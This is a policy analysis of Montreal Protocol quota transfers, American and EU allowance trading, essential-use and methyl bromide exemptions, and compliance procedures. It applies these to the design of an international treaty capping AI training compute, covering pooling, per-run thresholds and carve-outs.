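The current text of Article 2(5), published by the Ozone Secretariat, lets any party transfer any part of its production limit to another party for one or more yearly periods. For each group of chemicals, the two parties' combined production must stay within their combined limit. Both must notify the Secretariat of the transfer's terms and duration no later than the time of the transfer.

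Suppose two industrialised countries, A and B, made 40,000 and 20,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs in 1986, and their production limits have fallen to 50 percent of those amounts. Each has one factory, which now runs at half capacity. B closes its factory, transfers its whole production limit to A and imports the CFCs it needs.

| ODP-tonnes a year | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
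| Production limit | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Production | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Exports | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| **Consumption** | **20,000** | **10,000** | **20,000** | **10,000** |

Total production is still 30,000 ODP-tonnes, and each country consumes as much as before. If keeping a factory open costs $8 million a year regardless of output, the two countries together save that amount, less the cost of shipping. The Protocol's term for this is "industrial rationalization", which covers both transfers made for efficiency and those made to prevent shortages when plants close.

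The 1987 version, also published by the Ozone Secretariat, applied only to CFCs and required one of the two parties to have made less than 25,000 ODP-tonnes of them in 1986. Country B in the example would have qualified, but two large producers trading with each other could have used only the extra 10 to 15 percent that the treaty allowed every producer. The parties later dropped the size limit and extended the clause to the other main groups of chemicals, eventually including HFCs.

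In 1993 some parties asked whether a country could also transfer its right to make CFCs for developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat thought so in *Transfer of Production Rights under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol* (1993). It also concluded that developing countries were unlikely to receive transfers before 1999, because until then they had no production limits to combine with another country's.

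### The transfers on record

Little information about transfers is public. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Appendix II*, a guide to reporting duties, countries report transfers "as and when" they occur, separately from their yearly data. The Secretariat listed 16 compliance and data issues in its August 2026 report, and transfers were not among them. The amounts transferred tend to become public when the Secretariat has to explain why a country produced more than its own limit.

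Compliance documents give figures for at least four transfers. All involved CFCs that industrialised countries made for developing countries after ending most production for their own use.

| Year and recipient | Own limit | Limit received | Combined limit | Made for developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, Greece | 1,168 | 1,786 | 2,954 | 2,793 |
| 2005, Greece | 730 | 1,374 | 2,104 | 2,142 |
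| 2008, Spain | 408 | 1,045 | 1,452 | 1,082 |
| 2008, United States | 822 | 412 | 1,234 | 454 |

Both Greek transfers came from the United Kingdom. The 2008 figures are from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by Parties in accordance with Article 7* (2009), whose compliance table does not name the countries that gave up the rights. Spain would have exceeded its limit without the transfer. The United States made little more than half its own limit, so it did not need the extra.

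These quantities are tiny compared with production in the 1980s. The European Commission's *Statistical Factsheet* (2009) puts EU production of the five main CFCs at about 442,600 tonnes in 1986 and 8,554 in 2004. The British transfer of 2004 equalled about a fifth of EU production that year, but only 0.4 percent of the 1986 figure.

Greece broke the rules both times by failing to notify the Secretariat beforehand. For 2004, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/25*, the parties accepted that the combined limit covered Greek output, recorded the late notice as a breach and noted Greece's regret. A year later Greece gave late notice again and also produced 38 ODP-tonnes more than the combined limit allowed. It blamed errors in its 1995 data, which helped determine its baseline, and asked to revise them. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/21*, the Implementation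 Committee refused because Greece could not verify the new figures. By then Greece had stopped making CFCs, and the parties only cautioned it.

Too few transfers are known to estimate how much money they saved, and they may have increased production. In 2004, Greece used rights transferred from Britain to make 1,625 ODP-tonnes more than its own limit allowed. If British factories would have made that quantity anyway, the transfer only moved production, but if the rights would have gone unused, it raised world output that year, even though both countries obeyed the limits.

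### Consumption limits and the European Union

Consumption limits are much harder to transfer. Article 2(5 bis) allows transfers only of HCFC consumption, and only between industrialised countries. The country giving up part of its limit must also have consumed no more than 0.25 kilograms of CFCs per person in 1989. The United States consumed about five times that amount, so it could receive HCFC consumption from other countries but not transfer its own. Past CFC use raised a country's HCFC baseline, so the condition presumably stops heavy CFC users from selling the extra quota they gained from that use.

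Article 2(8) gives the European Union a broader right by letting the member states of a regional economic organisation meet their consumption limits jointly. One state can exceed its limit if the others stay far enough below theirs. The organisation and all its members must belong to the Protocol, and they must send the Secretariat the terms of their agreement before the reduction it covers takes effect. Unlike a transfer, the arrangement doesn't require a new notice each time consumption shifts between states.

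For HFCs the agreement can also cover production. For older chemicals each state has its own production limit, which is why the United Kingdom and Greece, both EU members at the time, needed a formal transfer. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/11*, France produced 598.9 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs in 2011 against a limit of 584.4, and the parties found it in breach. A transfer of 14.5 ODP-tonnes from a country with that much to spare, notified in time, would have made the same output legal.

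### American company allowances

The United States applied its national limits to companies through two kinds of allowance. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's regulations, *Title 40*, a company needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance to make a controlled substance, but only a consumption allowance to import it. If the company exported the substance to another party to the Protocol, it could get the consumption allowance back. The companies' accounts therefore added up to national production and consumption as the Protocol calculates them.

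The EPA gave out the first allowances free, in proportion to what each company had made and imported in 1986. Only five companies made CFCs in the United States, and DuPont had about half the market. A company that made 40,000 ODP-tonnes in 1986 could make 32,000 when the limit fell to 80 percent. If it wanted to leave the business early, it could sell its allowances to a rival.

Congress wanted every trade to slightly reduce the total, so the seller forfeits additional allowances equal to a percentage of those it sells. The deduction was 1 percent for CFCs and 0.1 percent for HCFCs, and is now 5 percent for HFCs. A company that sells allowances for 1,000 tonnes of an HFC therefore gives up allowances for 1,050.

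American companies could also trade with other countries, under stricter terms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 82.9* required a signed document from the other country's embassy, confirming that its government had lowered its own limit. The new limit had to be the lowest of three figures:

- the country's limit under the Protocol, minus the transfer
- its limit under its own law, minus the transfer
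- its average actual production over the previous three years, minus the transfer

The last figure prevented transfers of unused quota from raising world output. If a country was allowed to make 10,000 tonnes but made only 6,000, and it transferred 2,000 to an American company, the Protocol alone would lower its limit to 8,000. It could keep making 6,000 while the American company made 2,000 more, so world output would rise by 2,000. The American rule required a new limit of 4,000, so the country would have to cut its own production by 2,000 to offset the American company's increase.

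A similar test applied when an American company transferred allowances abroad. The EPA could also refuse such a transfer because of economic hardship, effects on trade or the environment, or the amount of unused allowances that American companies held. Most international trading of ordinary allowances ended with the phase-out in 1996. Methyl bromide was an exception, and the United States could still receive rights to supply developing countries, as the 2008 figures show.

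These rules are better than the Protocol's own. Article 2(5) requires the countries' combined production to stay within their combined limits, whether or not the country giving up a limit had any use for it.

### Savings and windfalls

Trading probably saved money, but the evidence is weak. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, reported in a 2003 survey of environmental markets that 34 companies had made 80 trades by 1991. Trading was cheap and simple, which makes savings more likely, but Stavins found no study that had estimated them.

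When a quota makes a product scarce, its price rises, and the companies that hold free allowances keep the increase as a windfall. At the 80 percent step in the 1987 schedule, the United States could consume 244,771 ODP-tonnes of CFCs a year. If scarcity raised the price by $1 a kilogram, the allowance holders would have gained about $245 million a year while making and importing less.

Congress responded with a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, which began in 1990 at $1.37 a pound for CFC-11 and CFC-12, or about $3 a kilogram. By 1995 the rate was $5.35 a pound. The tax recovered much of the windfall, and it may have cut CFC use more than the allowances did, so it is hard to credit the American phase-out to trading. A government could avoid the windfall by auctioning the allowances, but companies that expect free ones have a good reason to support the quota, and their support can justify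 giving the allowances away.

### European quotas and new entrants

A 1994 EU regulation also described production transfers as deals between companies, defining them as one producer handing production to another, either within a member state or between parties to the Protocol.

The American CFC system gave newcomers no allowances, which mattered little because the CFC market would soon close. The HFC market would last for decades, so when the EU began its HFC quota in 2015, it gave 89 percent to companies with past sales and kept 11 percent for others, who only had to declare that they planned to make or import HFCs. Companies in both groups received their quota for free.

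In 2017 and 2018, as the limit fell to 63 percent of its starting level, the prices of common refrigerants rose several-fold. Quota became valuable and smuggling more profitable. The number of companies with a share of the reserve grew from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

For example, if 100 companies equally share a reserve of 11 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, each gets 110,000 tonnes. An owner who registers ten companies will hold ten of 109 shares, or about a million tonnes. Once others do the same and 1,100 companies share the reserve, each gets 10,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, which is only about seven tonnes of the refrigerant HFC-134a and hardly enough to sustain a real import business.

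In 2019 the EU began to treat companies with the same ultimate owner as one applicant. A 2024 regulation also required applicants to have experience in the chemicals trade or in servicing equipment, and introduced a charge of €3 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, which recovers part of the windfall. The EU was right to leave room for newcomers, since quotas based only on past sales would have protected existing importers from competition. But it gave valuable quotas to anyone who applied, and took years to correct this.

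### A cap-and-trade proposal for AI

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for AI companies, to reduce emissions from data centres and help smaller companies compete. The cap would apply to inference but not training, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all computation would be unrealistic and would damage research. The proposal therefore covers almost the opposite of what a training budget would, but it is the most detailed account of how companies might trade compute.

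Bornstein and Bedi consider two ways to hand out free allowances. Under grandfathering, company i receives

Aᵢ = γ × Hᵢ,

where Hᵢ is its past use and γ is a fraction that falls over time. This is the Montreal formula of a baseline multiplied by a percentage. They prefer benchmarking, in which

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ.

Here Oᵢ is the number of operations the company performs, B is a standard for the power needed per operation, and Cᵢ is an adjustment that can reward clean energy or punish past violations. A company whose own power use per operation is Eᵢ can then perform

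Fᵢ = Aᵢ ÷ Eᵢ

operations. If it uses less power per operation than the standard, it will have allowances left over, which it can sell or save for a later year.

They also offer a proof that trading reduces computation. In their model a company performs x operations at a cost of a each, and the benefit of more computation gradually diminishes at a rate set by k. Without a cap, the company's best choice is

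x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1)).

If it can buy and sell allowances at a price of b per operation, the best choice becomes

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

which is lower whenever b is above zero. With k = 1 and a and b both 0.01, for example, the company cuts its computation from 10 units to about 7.1.

The algebra is right, but it assumes the price that a cap is supposed to create. Suppose every company in the example receives allowances for 10 units. At that price, each wants to use 7.1 and sell 2.9, so there are no buyers. The price falls to zero, and every company goes back to using 10. The reduction depends on a regulator issuing fewer allowances than companies want, and the proof doesn't show that the benchmark formula would set the number that low.

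Benchmarking is a particularly poor fit for a national compute budget because the allowances grow with the computing that companies do. Suppose a company performs 10²⁷ operations at exactly the standard efficiency, with C set to 1. It gets enough allowances to perform another 10²⁷. If it halves its power use per operation before the standard changes, the same allowances cover 2 × 10²⁷. This may be acceptable if the goal is to save electricity, but a government with a fixed compute budget needs to know the total number of operations in advance.

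### Company shares of a training budget

A government could divide a fixed training budget by grandfathering, which gives companies free allowances based on their past use, but this would create a large windfall. If a world budget of 10²⁹ FLOP were divided according to the March 2025 shares, the American quota would be 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An H100 running at 40 percent of full speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the quota would cover about 53 billion H100-hours a year. If scarcity added 20 cents to the value of each hour, the free allowances would be worth $10.5 billion a year, and most would go to the few companies that already dominate AI.

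Bornstein and Bedi favour free allowances because companies might otherwise move to countries with looser rules. That is a real danger for one country acting alone, but a weaker argument under a treaty that covers every country with large data centres. Auctioning the allowances instead would raise money for the public, but it could leave the richest companies with most of the compute, so a government that wanted competition would have to reserve some for others.

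The EU's experience suggests that officials running such a reserve would have to treat all companies with the same owner as one applicant and require evidence that each applicant can train a model. They should also look beyond ownership, because a nominally independent start-up could win a share of the reserve and then train a model that a larger company had designed and would receive.

### Pooled training runs

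Trading CFC quotas between countries does no harm to the ozone layer as long as it leaves total production unchanged, since it makes no difference where the CFCs escape. Training compute does not work this way, because a developer can put the whole amount into one model. If two countries each have a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, neither can train a model that takes more than that. If one transfers its budget to the other, the total stays the same, but the recipient can now carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁵. In general, if the budgets are B₁ to Bₙ, the largest possible run without pooling is the largest single budget. With pooling it is

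B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ.

The difference is greatest when many countries have small budgets. Under the 5 percent reserve for 150 countries, each country's share would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of the 10²⁷ FLOP at which *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would ban training. If all 150 countries pooled their shares, they could carry out a single run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times that threshold.

Pooling would change much less for the largest countries. The United States could already put its whole budget of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP into one run, and adding all of China's would increase that by only a fifth. For the risk of a single dangerous model, the size of the largest budgets is therefore a greater concern than trade between small ones.

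Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused allowances for later years, which is sensible for inference. But saving pools allowances over time, so under a training budget, a country that saved its allowance for four years could carry out a run in the fifth that is five times as large as one year's allowance permits.

### A ban on pooling

A simple ban on transferring or saving training compute would be easy to get around. One country could train a model up to the limit of its budget and send the parameters to another, which would continue the training on its own budget. The model would then have been trained with both countries' compute, even though neither had transferred any quota.

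To stop this, inspectors would have to add up all the computation used to train a model, whichever countries supplied it. The secure "receipts" proposed for catching developers who save and restart a run could also be used for this. But once inspectors can count a model's total compute, the treaty can limit that total directly. If the threshold is T, the largest permitted run is the smaller of T and the available budget, so no transfer can raise it above T.

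A per-run threshold is therefore better than a ban. It would also preserve the benefits of trade. Several small countries might want to train one medical model together in an efficient data centre, and inspectors could monitor that more easily than a separate project in each country. A threshold would not stop a developer from splitting a project into many smaller models, each below T. A buyer with a large quota could also still run more experiments than anyone else and use the results to improve its training methods.

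### Limits on buyers and sellers

A limit on each buyer's purchases would address this, but its form matters. If a treaty let every country buy an amount equal to up to 10 percent of its own quota, the United States could buy 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than the entire reserve for the 150 small countries. A ceiling on each buyer's share of the world total would also be awkward, because the United States would start with 75 percent. An absolute ceiling on purchases, such as 10²⁶ FLOP a year for any country, would restrain large buyers more than small ones. It would have to cover companies and their affiliates too, or a developer could buy through firms in several countries.

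Unused quota is a harder problem. Most of the 150 countries don't have enough chips to use their allowances soon, and letting them sell the unused part to countries that do would increase the world's total computing. The American rule on past production would prevent this, since a country that had trained nothing would have nothing to sell. But it would also remove the only immediate value of the allowances to poor countries. If negotiators want a small total, they should forbid such sales and pay those countries in some other way. If they allow sales, they should set the world budget on the assumption that countries will use all of it.

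Compute transfers would also need approval in advance. When Greece notified the Secretariat late, the parties could still check the figures afterwards and lost nothing by the delay. A large training run can finish in a few months, so late notice would arrive after the model had been trained.

Transfers of chip production would be much safer. Chip factories are so expensive that closing one and moving its quota elsewhere could save far more than the same step did with CFCs. Under production quotas like those Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, one country could make another's share of the chips, much as A made CFCs for B in the example above. The danger depends on who ends up with the chips, so the treaty would need separate limits on the computing power each country may hold, and countries should not be allowed to buy or sell room under those limits.

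## Exemptions for essential and critical uses

Once the limit for a chemical has fallen to zero, a country has no quota left to transfer. If it still needs the chemical, it has to ask the other parties for an exemption, which lets it make or import a stated amount in a stated year. The parties have granted exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers, strawberry plants and the Space Shuttle's rocket motors. Nearly all of these exemptions have ended.

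### The essential-use test

The parties agreed on the test in Copenhagen in 1992, at the same meeting that brought the CFC ban forward to 1996. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it meets two conditions:

- it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life
- no technically and economically feasible alternative is available that is acceptable for health and the environment

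Even an essential use doesn't justify new production if the country can get enough of the chemical from stocks or recycling. The user must also have taken all economically feasible steps to use less and to reduce emissions.

A company can argue that a substitute costs too much to be feasible, but losing profits or customers does not make its product necessary for health or safety.

### From application to accounting report

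The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reviews the requests. Its *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) describes the procedure. A company first applies to its own government, which decides whether to nominate the use. Nominations are due by 31 January. A committee of specialists then checks the nomination, sometimes by visiting the factory, and the panel reports by 30 April. Delegates discuss the report in the summer, and the Meeting of the Parties decides in the autumn. A company whose use is exempted still has to find a supplier, because an exemption permits production but does not require it.

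Each January, governments with past exemptions also account for what happened to the chemical. InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, reproduces the form, which uses this sum:

left in stock = in stock at start + acquired − used − destroyed

The panel reviews the quantity every year and the need for the use every two years. By 2005 it had recommended only four kinds of use: inhalers, Space Shuttle rocket motors, laboratory work and firefighting in Russia. It had declined to recommend CFCs for servicing refrigerators. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in an early round the panel also turned down five European countries that wanted CFC-113 for fingerprinting, because alternatives existed. The panel did, however, ask the parties to consider whether courts would accept the alternatives.

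### Twenty years of asthma inhalers

Asthma inhalers once used CFCs to propel a dose of medicine into the lungs. The European Commission (1998) estimated that the world used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make 500 million inhalers, or 20 grams each. These inhalers account for most of the CFC exemptions in the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*:

| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
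|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | 2006 | 2,039 |
| 1997 | 13,531 | 2007 | 1,928 |
| 1998 | 11,989 | 2008 | 937 |
| 1999 | 9,882 | 2009 | 682 |
| 2000 | 8,367 | 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2001 | 6,793 | 2011 | 1,263 |
| 2002 | 7,134 | 2012 | 908 |
| 2003 | 7,049 | 2013 | 696 |
| 2004 | 7,720 | 2014 | 532 |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 2015 | 258 |

The first CFC-free inhaler for salbutamol, a common asthma drug, went on sale in Britain in 1994, two years before these exemptions began. But companies also had to develop CFC-free inhalers for other drugs and get them approved country by country. UNEP's *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee* adds that the new inhalers could cost more than poor patients could afford.

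Progress stalled between 2001 and 2004. In 2003 the parties told each industrialised country to submit a plan with a date for its last request for CFCs for salbutamol inhalers. Any country without a plan would get no more CFCs for essential uses after the 2005 meeting. The Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties* shows the European Union's amount falling from 3,928 tonnes in 2004 to 1,030 in 2005, and the American amount from 2,975 to 1,902. Substitutes were already on sale, so the deadline probably sped up a change that had begun.

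The approved amounts were ceilings, and governments could allow less. For 2007 the parties approved 1,000 tonnes for the United States, but EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* allocated only 167 to companies.

The jump in 2010 occurred because the CFC ban reached developing countries that year, and nine of them needed exemptions for inhalers they had previously made within their ordinary limits. But world use of CFCs in inhalers was falling, from about 2,300 tonnes in 2009 to a projected 2,000 in 2010. India received 344 tonnes for 2010 and nothing afterwards. China, where use had been growing by 15 to 30 percent a year, received the last inhaler exemption, 183 tonnes for 2015. The other 75 tonnes exempted that year went to Russia's aerospace industry.

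### Methyl bromide and market disruption

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Industrialised countries had to stop by 2005, except for "critical" uses. The parties had defined these in 1997 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, which differed greatly from the earlier test. A use was critical if going without methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption", even if the use was not necessary for health or safety.

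The country requesting an exemption decided for itself whether the market would be harmed. The parties asked the technical panel to review only the other conditions, such as stocks and alternatives. An alternative had to be feasible for the particular user and suited to the crops and circumstances in the request, so a grower could argue that a method used elsewhere would not work on local soil.

Under the normal phaseout schedule for methyl bromide, industrialised countries could consume 30 percent of their 1991 baselines in 2003 and 2004, and nothing in 2005. The United States requested a critical use exemption for 2005 equal to 39 percent of its baseline, according to EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. If the parties had approved the full request, the United States could have consumed more methyl bromide in the first year of the ban than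 in the year before.

The parties could not agree at their 2003 meeting, so they held their first extraordinary Meeting of the Parties in Montreal in March 2004. UNEP records two rounds of informal talks beforehand, in Buenos Aires and Montreal. Chemistry World reported that the meeting granted exemptions to 11 developed countries. These totalled over 12,500 tonnes, according to Down To Earth (2004). The compromise limited new American supplies to 30 percent of the baseline and required the rest to come from stocks. Later additions raised the total for all industrialised countries to 16,050 tonnes and the American exemption to 37 percent of the country's baseline.

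TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) gives the amounts for industrialised countries up to 2024:

| Year of use | Nominated (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | US share of approved amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 60% |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 74% |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 81% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 88% |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 92% |
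| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 91% |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0% |

From 2005 to 2009 the parties approved about 85 percent of what governments asked for, so most of the decline in approved exemptions came from smaller requests. The review may still have kept those requests down. The extraordinary meeting had told countries with exemptions to plan for reductions and avoid increasing use, and the committee later treated each approved amount as the baseline for the next request.

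The rule about using stocks first was less effective. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the country's entire exemption for 2005. At the end of 2005 they still held 9,974 tonnes, but the official accounting form showed only 443 because it covered what they had acquired under the exemption and left out older stocks. The stocks belonged to private companies, and some were for quarantine, emergencies or customers abroad, so the government could not assign them all to farmers. Even so, it is hard to see why growers needed so much new methyl bromide.

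The parties managed CFCs for inhalers better. From 2004 they asked governments to aim to keep no more than one year's supply in stock, including CFCs made before the ban, and to reduce their exemption requests accordingly.

### The last exemptions

Developing countries' own ban on methyl bromide took effect in 2015, and four of them received exemptions, which peaked at 388 tonnes in 2016 and fell to 19 tonnes in 2023. By 2025 one exemption was left, for 2.85 tonnes at a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. The committee that reviewed it had 18 members from 15 countries. It met for four days in Vietnam and had no other nominations to review.

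The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records Canada's promise not to request another critical-use exemption for methyl bromide for 2026. In June 2025, Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) lists four volumes of work for the year, none about critical-use requests.

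This does not prove that all farmers have stopped. In 2024, TEAP thought unreported stocks could still amount to about 1,000 tonnes, and Argentina reported 19 ODP-tonnes of consumption for 2025 without an exemption. The Ozone Secretariat was still waiting for an explanation in August 2026.

### What made exemptions shrink or persist

The two tests led to exemptions of very different sizes. The American CFC exemption in 1996 was 4,263 tonnes, or about 1.4 percent of what the country had consumed in 1986. The first American exemption for methyl bromide was 37 percent of the country's baseline. The sizes differed partly because most CFC users had substitutes by 1996, while no single replacement for methyl bromide suited every crop. The wording of the tests also mattered, since a tomato grower could hardly have shown that fumigating a field was necessary for public health.

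Despite the looser test, methyl bromide exemptions for industrialised countries fell by 97 percent in their first ten years, compared with 85 percent for CFC exemptions. Both kinds of exemption expired, so a government that wanted more had to apply again and explain why its users hadn't switched. Quarantine fumigation, which the treaty excludes from its limits without a vote, still uses thousands of tonnes of methyl bromide a year.

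Yearly review worked less well on the last few users. Canada's exemption stayed at 5.261 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2020, and the Space Shuttle programme got about 60 tonnes of methyl chloroform, a solvent, each year from 1996 to 2001. Requests this small probably attracted little pressure to cut them.

Some users needed exemptions because other regulations blocked the alternatives. Concerns about groundwater kept the Canadian nursery from using the main alternative fumigants. China needed carbon tetrachloride to test water for oil because its national standard required that method. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVII/2*, the parties allowed China 70 tonnes for 2016 and urged it to finish revising the standard. China's last exemption for this use was for 65 tonnes in 2018.

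Most laboratory work never had to go through this process. The parties gave laboratories everywhere a joint exemption for 1996 and 1997, extended it, and have since made it indefinite for everything except HFCs. Japan produced 7.9 ODP-tonnes of carbon tetrachloride under it in 2025. The parties can remove particular uses, and in 1999 they decided to end the exemption for testing water for oil and taking fingerprints from 2002. A standing exemption makes sense for such small quantities, since reviewing every laboratory each year would take more work than the results could justify.

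### Exemptions from a budget above zero

CFC exemptions began when the ordinary limit was already zero. A compute budget would start well above zero, so a country could use an exemption to free part of its ordinary budget for something else.

Suppose a country has a training budget of 10²⁷ FLOP and plans to spend 9 × 10²⁶ on commercial models and 10²⁶ on a medical one. If reviewers exempt the medical model, the country can spend the whole 10²⁷ on commercial models, so an exemption meant for medicine would allow another 10²⁶ FLOP of commercial training.

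A compute treaty could adapt the Protocol's rule on stocks by requiring a government to use its own budget for a project before asking for more, even if that meant cancelling less important runs. The government could request an exemption only if the project was too large for its whole budget. These exemptions would mostly help small countries. Large countries would need them mainly under a per-run threshold, which can rule out a useful model however much of the budget is left.

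### The carve-out clause in the MIRI draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes such exemptions, which it calls "carveouts", and gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. Carveouts could allow supervised training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft otherwise bans, or give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a presumption of approval.

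Each exemption would need a two-thirds vote of a 15-member Executive Council, and the Director-General of the treaty's agency would have to consider the activity safe. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. If all 15 members voted, ten could approve an exemption over the objections of both the United States and China. Neither government is likely to accept that for a run it considers dangerous.

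Unlike Decision IV/25, the clause does not require the activity to be necessary or the applicant to lack alternatives. This difference is reasonable up to a point. The damage from a CFC doesn't depend on what it is used for, so the parties only had to judge whether the use was worth the damage. Training runs differ in how dangerous they are, and safety should come first.

But if safety is the only test, exemptions could keep growing in number, since many projects will look safe. The clause also sets no expiry date or maximum amount. Both would be easy to add, and the record of methyl bromide suggests that an expiry date would do more than a strict definition to reduce exemptions over time.

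### Review without trade secrets

To judge a request, the inhaler committee mostly needed to know which drug the inhaler contained, where the company would sell it, how much CFC the company held and what alternatives patients had. It could decide without knowing how the company made its product. An AI developer would find it harder to justify a large training run without revealing secrets, because the compute a run needs depends on its data, model design and training methods.

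The companion draft's rules for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP show one way to handle this. A developer would submit all its training code before starting. The agency's staff could examine the data under supervision, with their access logged and protection against copying. They would keep what they learned confidential unless the run broke the treaty.

These rules would make it harder to steal files, but a reviewer could still remember a good idea and use it later at a competitor. The methyl bromide committee asks its members to declare their interests. Declarations would not be enough for AI, where many of the people best able to judge a request work for the applicant's rivals. A compute treaty would need permanent staff, probably with a ban on joining an AI company for some time after they leave.

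Reviewers could also examine the alternatives instead of the applicant's methods. The applicant would state the task and the compute it wanted, and an independent laboratory would test whether existing models, or versions of them adapted with little compute, could already do the job. The laboratory would learn the applicant's goal but not its methods. This could work for medicine or weather forecasting, but a government that wanted a model for its armed forces would probably refuse to describe even the task.

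### Alternatives to a training run

Officials could identify when an alternative to a CFC inhaler had become available. The US Food and Drug Administration ended the essential-use status of CFC inhalers for albuterol (salbutamol) from 31 December 2008. By then, two CFC-free versions had been on the market for years.

"No feasible alternative" can have a similar meaning for a training run if the task is fixed, such as detecting a certain cancer in scans with a stated error rate. But if the developer's goal is a better model than any that exists, no existing model could be an alternative, so every attempt to build the world's most capable model would pass the test.

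Waiting is also an alternative. If algorithmic progress keeps cutting the compute needed by a factor of three a year, a run that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would fall below a ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 25 months. The treaty would have to specify how long an applicant could reasonably wait, since two years may be acceptable for better translation software but not for a model that could help contain an epidemic.

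Slow reviews would make this worse. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* explains that each round of methyl bromide exemptions took up to three years from a grower's application to the final American rule. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 27. If the reviewers approved the original amount, the developer could build something far more capable than it had described, so the reviewers would have to recalculate the amount shortly before the run began.

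Negotiators should also avoid any test based on market disruption, because almost every leading developer could argue that losing a large run would disrupt its market. The United States, with its large share of the world's AI computing power, would probably dominate the requests, as it did with methyl bromide.

### Keeping exempted compute to its purpose

A data centre can switch from a medical model to something else overnight, so an exemption should cover a number of operations rather than a number of chips. It could allow, say, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one data centre between two dates, and any unused part should lapse. An accounting report like the one for CFCs could then compare the operations approved with those performed.

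Inspectors would also need to watch the training run itself. The companion draft would let the agency request copies of a model during training and pause the run if worrying abilities appeared. This would help catch a developer that had lied about the run's purpose, if the inspectors knew what to test for.

The finished model is harder to control than the chips. A model trained only to read scans has few other uses, but a general model that answers doctors' questions may also write software or help design weapons. An exemption for general models would need lasting rules on who could hold and adapt the parameters, whereas the parties to the Protocol had little reason to track an inhaler after its sale.

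Emergency exemptions would be risky for the same reason. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency after notifying the Secretariat, and the parties review the use afterwards. That amount is seven times Canada's last exemption, but it still does little harm. If a government trained a dangerous model in an emergency, a later review could not undo it. A compute treaty could instead let governments run existing models freely in an emergency, but require approval before they trained new ones beyond the usual limits.

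## Reporting, trade restrictions and responses to missed limits

A country that exceeds its limit without an exemption violates the Montreal Protocol. The treaty has no inspectors, so the other parties normally learn of a violation from the figures that the country itself reports each year. Enforcement has relied far more on questions, advice and funding than on punishment.

### From the yearly form to a plan of action

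Under Article 7, each party reports how much of every controlled substance it made, destroyed, used as feedstock, imported and exported. The figures are due by 30 September of the following year. The Ozone Secretariat uses them to calculate each party's production and consumption and compare the results with that party's limits.

If a country's result exceeds its limit, the Secretariat asks the government to explain. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), which contains the non-compliance procedure, normally gives the government three months to reply. Unresolved cases go to the Implementation Committee, which has ten member parties and usually meets twice a year. Another party can also start a case by complaining, and a government can report itself. The Committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, and in July 2026 a Secretariat official knew of no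 time it had done so.

The Committee makes recommendations, and the yearly Meeting of the Parties decides. A confirmed breach usually leads to a plan of action, in which the government promises to reach certain levels by certain dates and lists the laws it will use.

Resolving a missed limit takes a long time even when the government cooperates. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines used HFCs equal to 45,975 tonnes of CO2 in 2024, against a limit of 25,280. In November 2025 the parties found it in breach and rejected its first plan, which would have taken until 2035. The government had already cut import quotas sharply in January 2025, and the country's consumption that year was within the limit. But the cut left too little refrigerant for repairs, so the government raised the quota for 2026 and now aims to return to compliance by 2027. The Committee sent this revised plan to the parties' November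 2026 meeting, 34 months after the start of 2024.

### Help, warnings and suspension

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three kinds of response:

- help with data, technology, money or training
- formal cautions
- suspension of rights under the treaty, including rights to trade, transfer production or receive money

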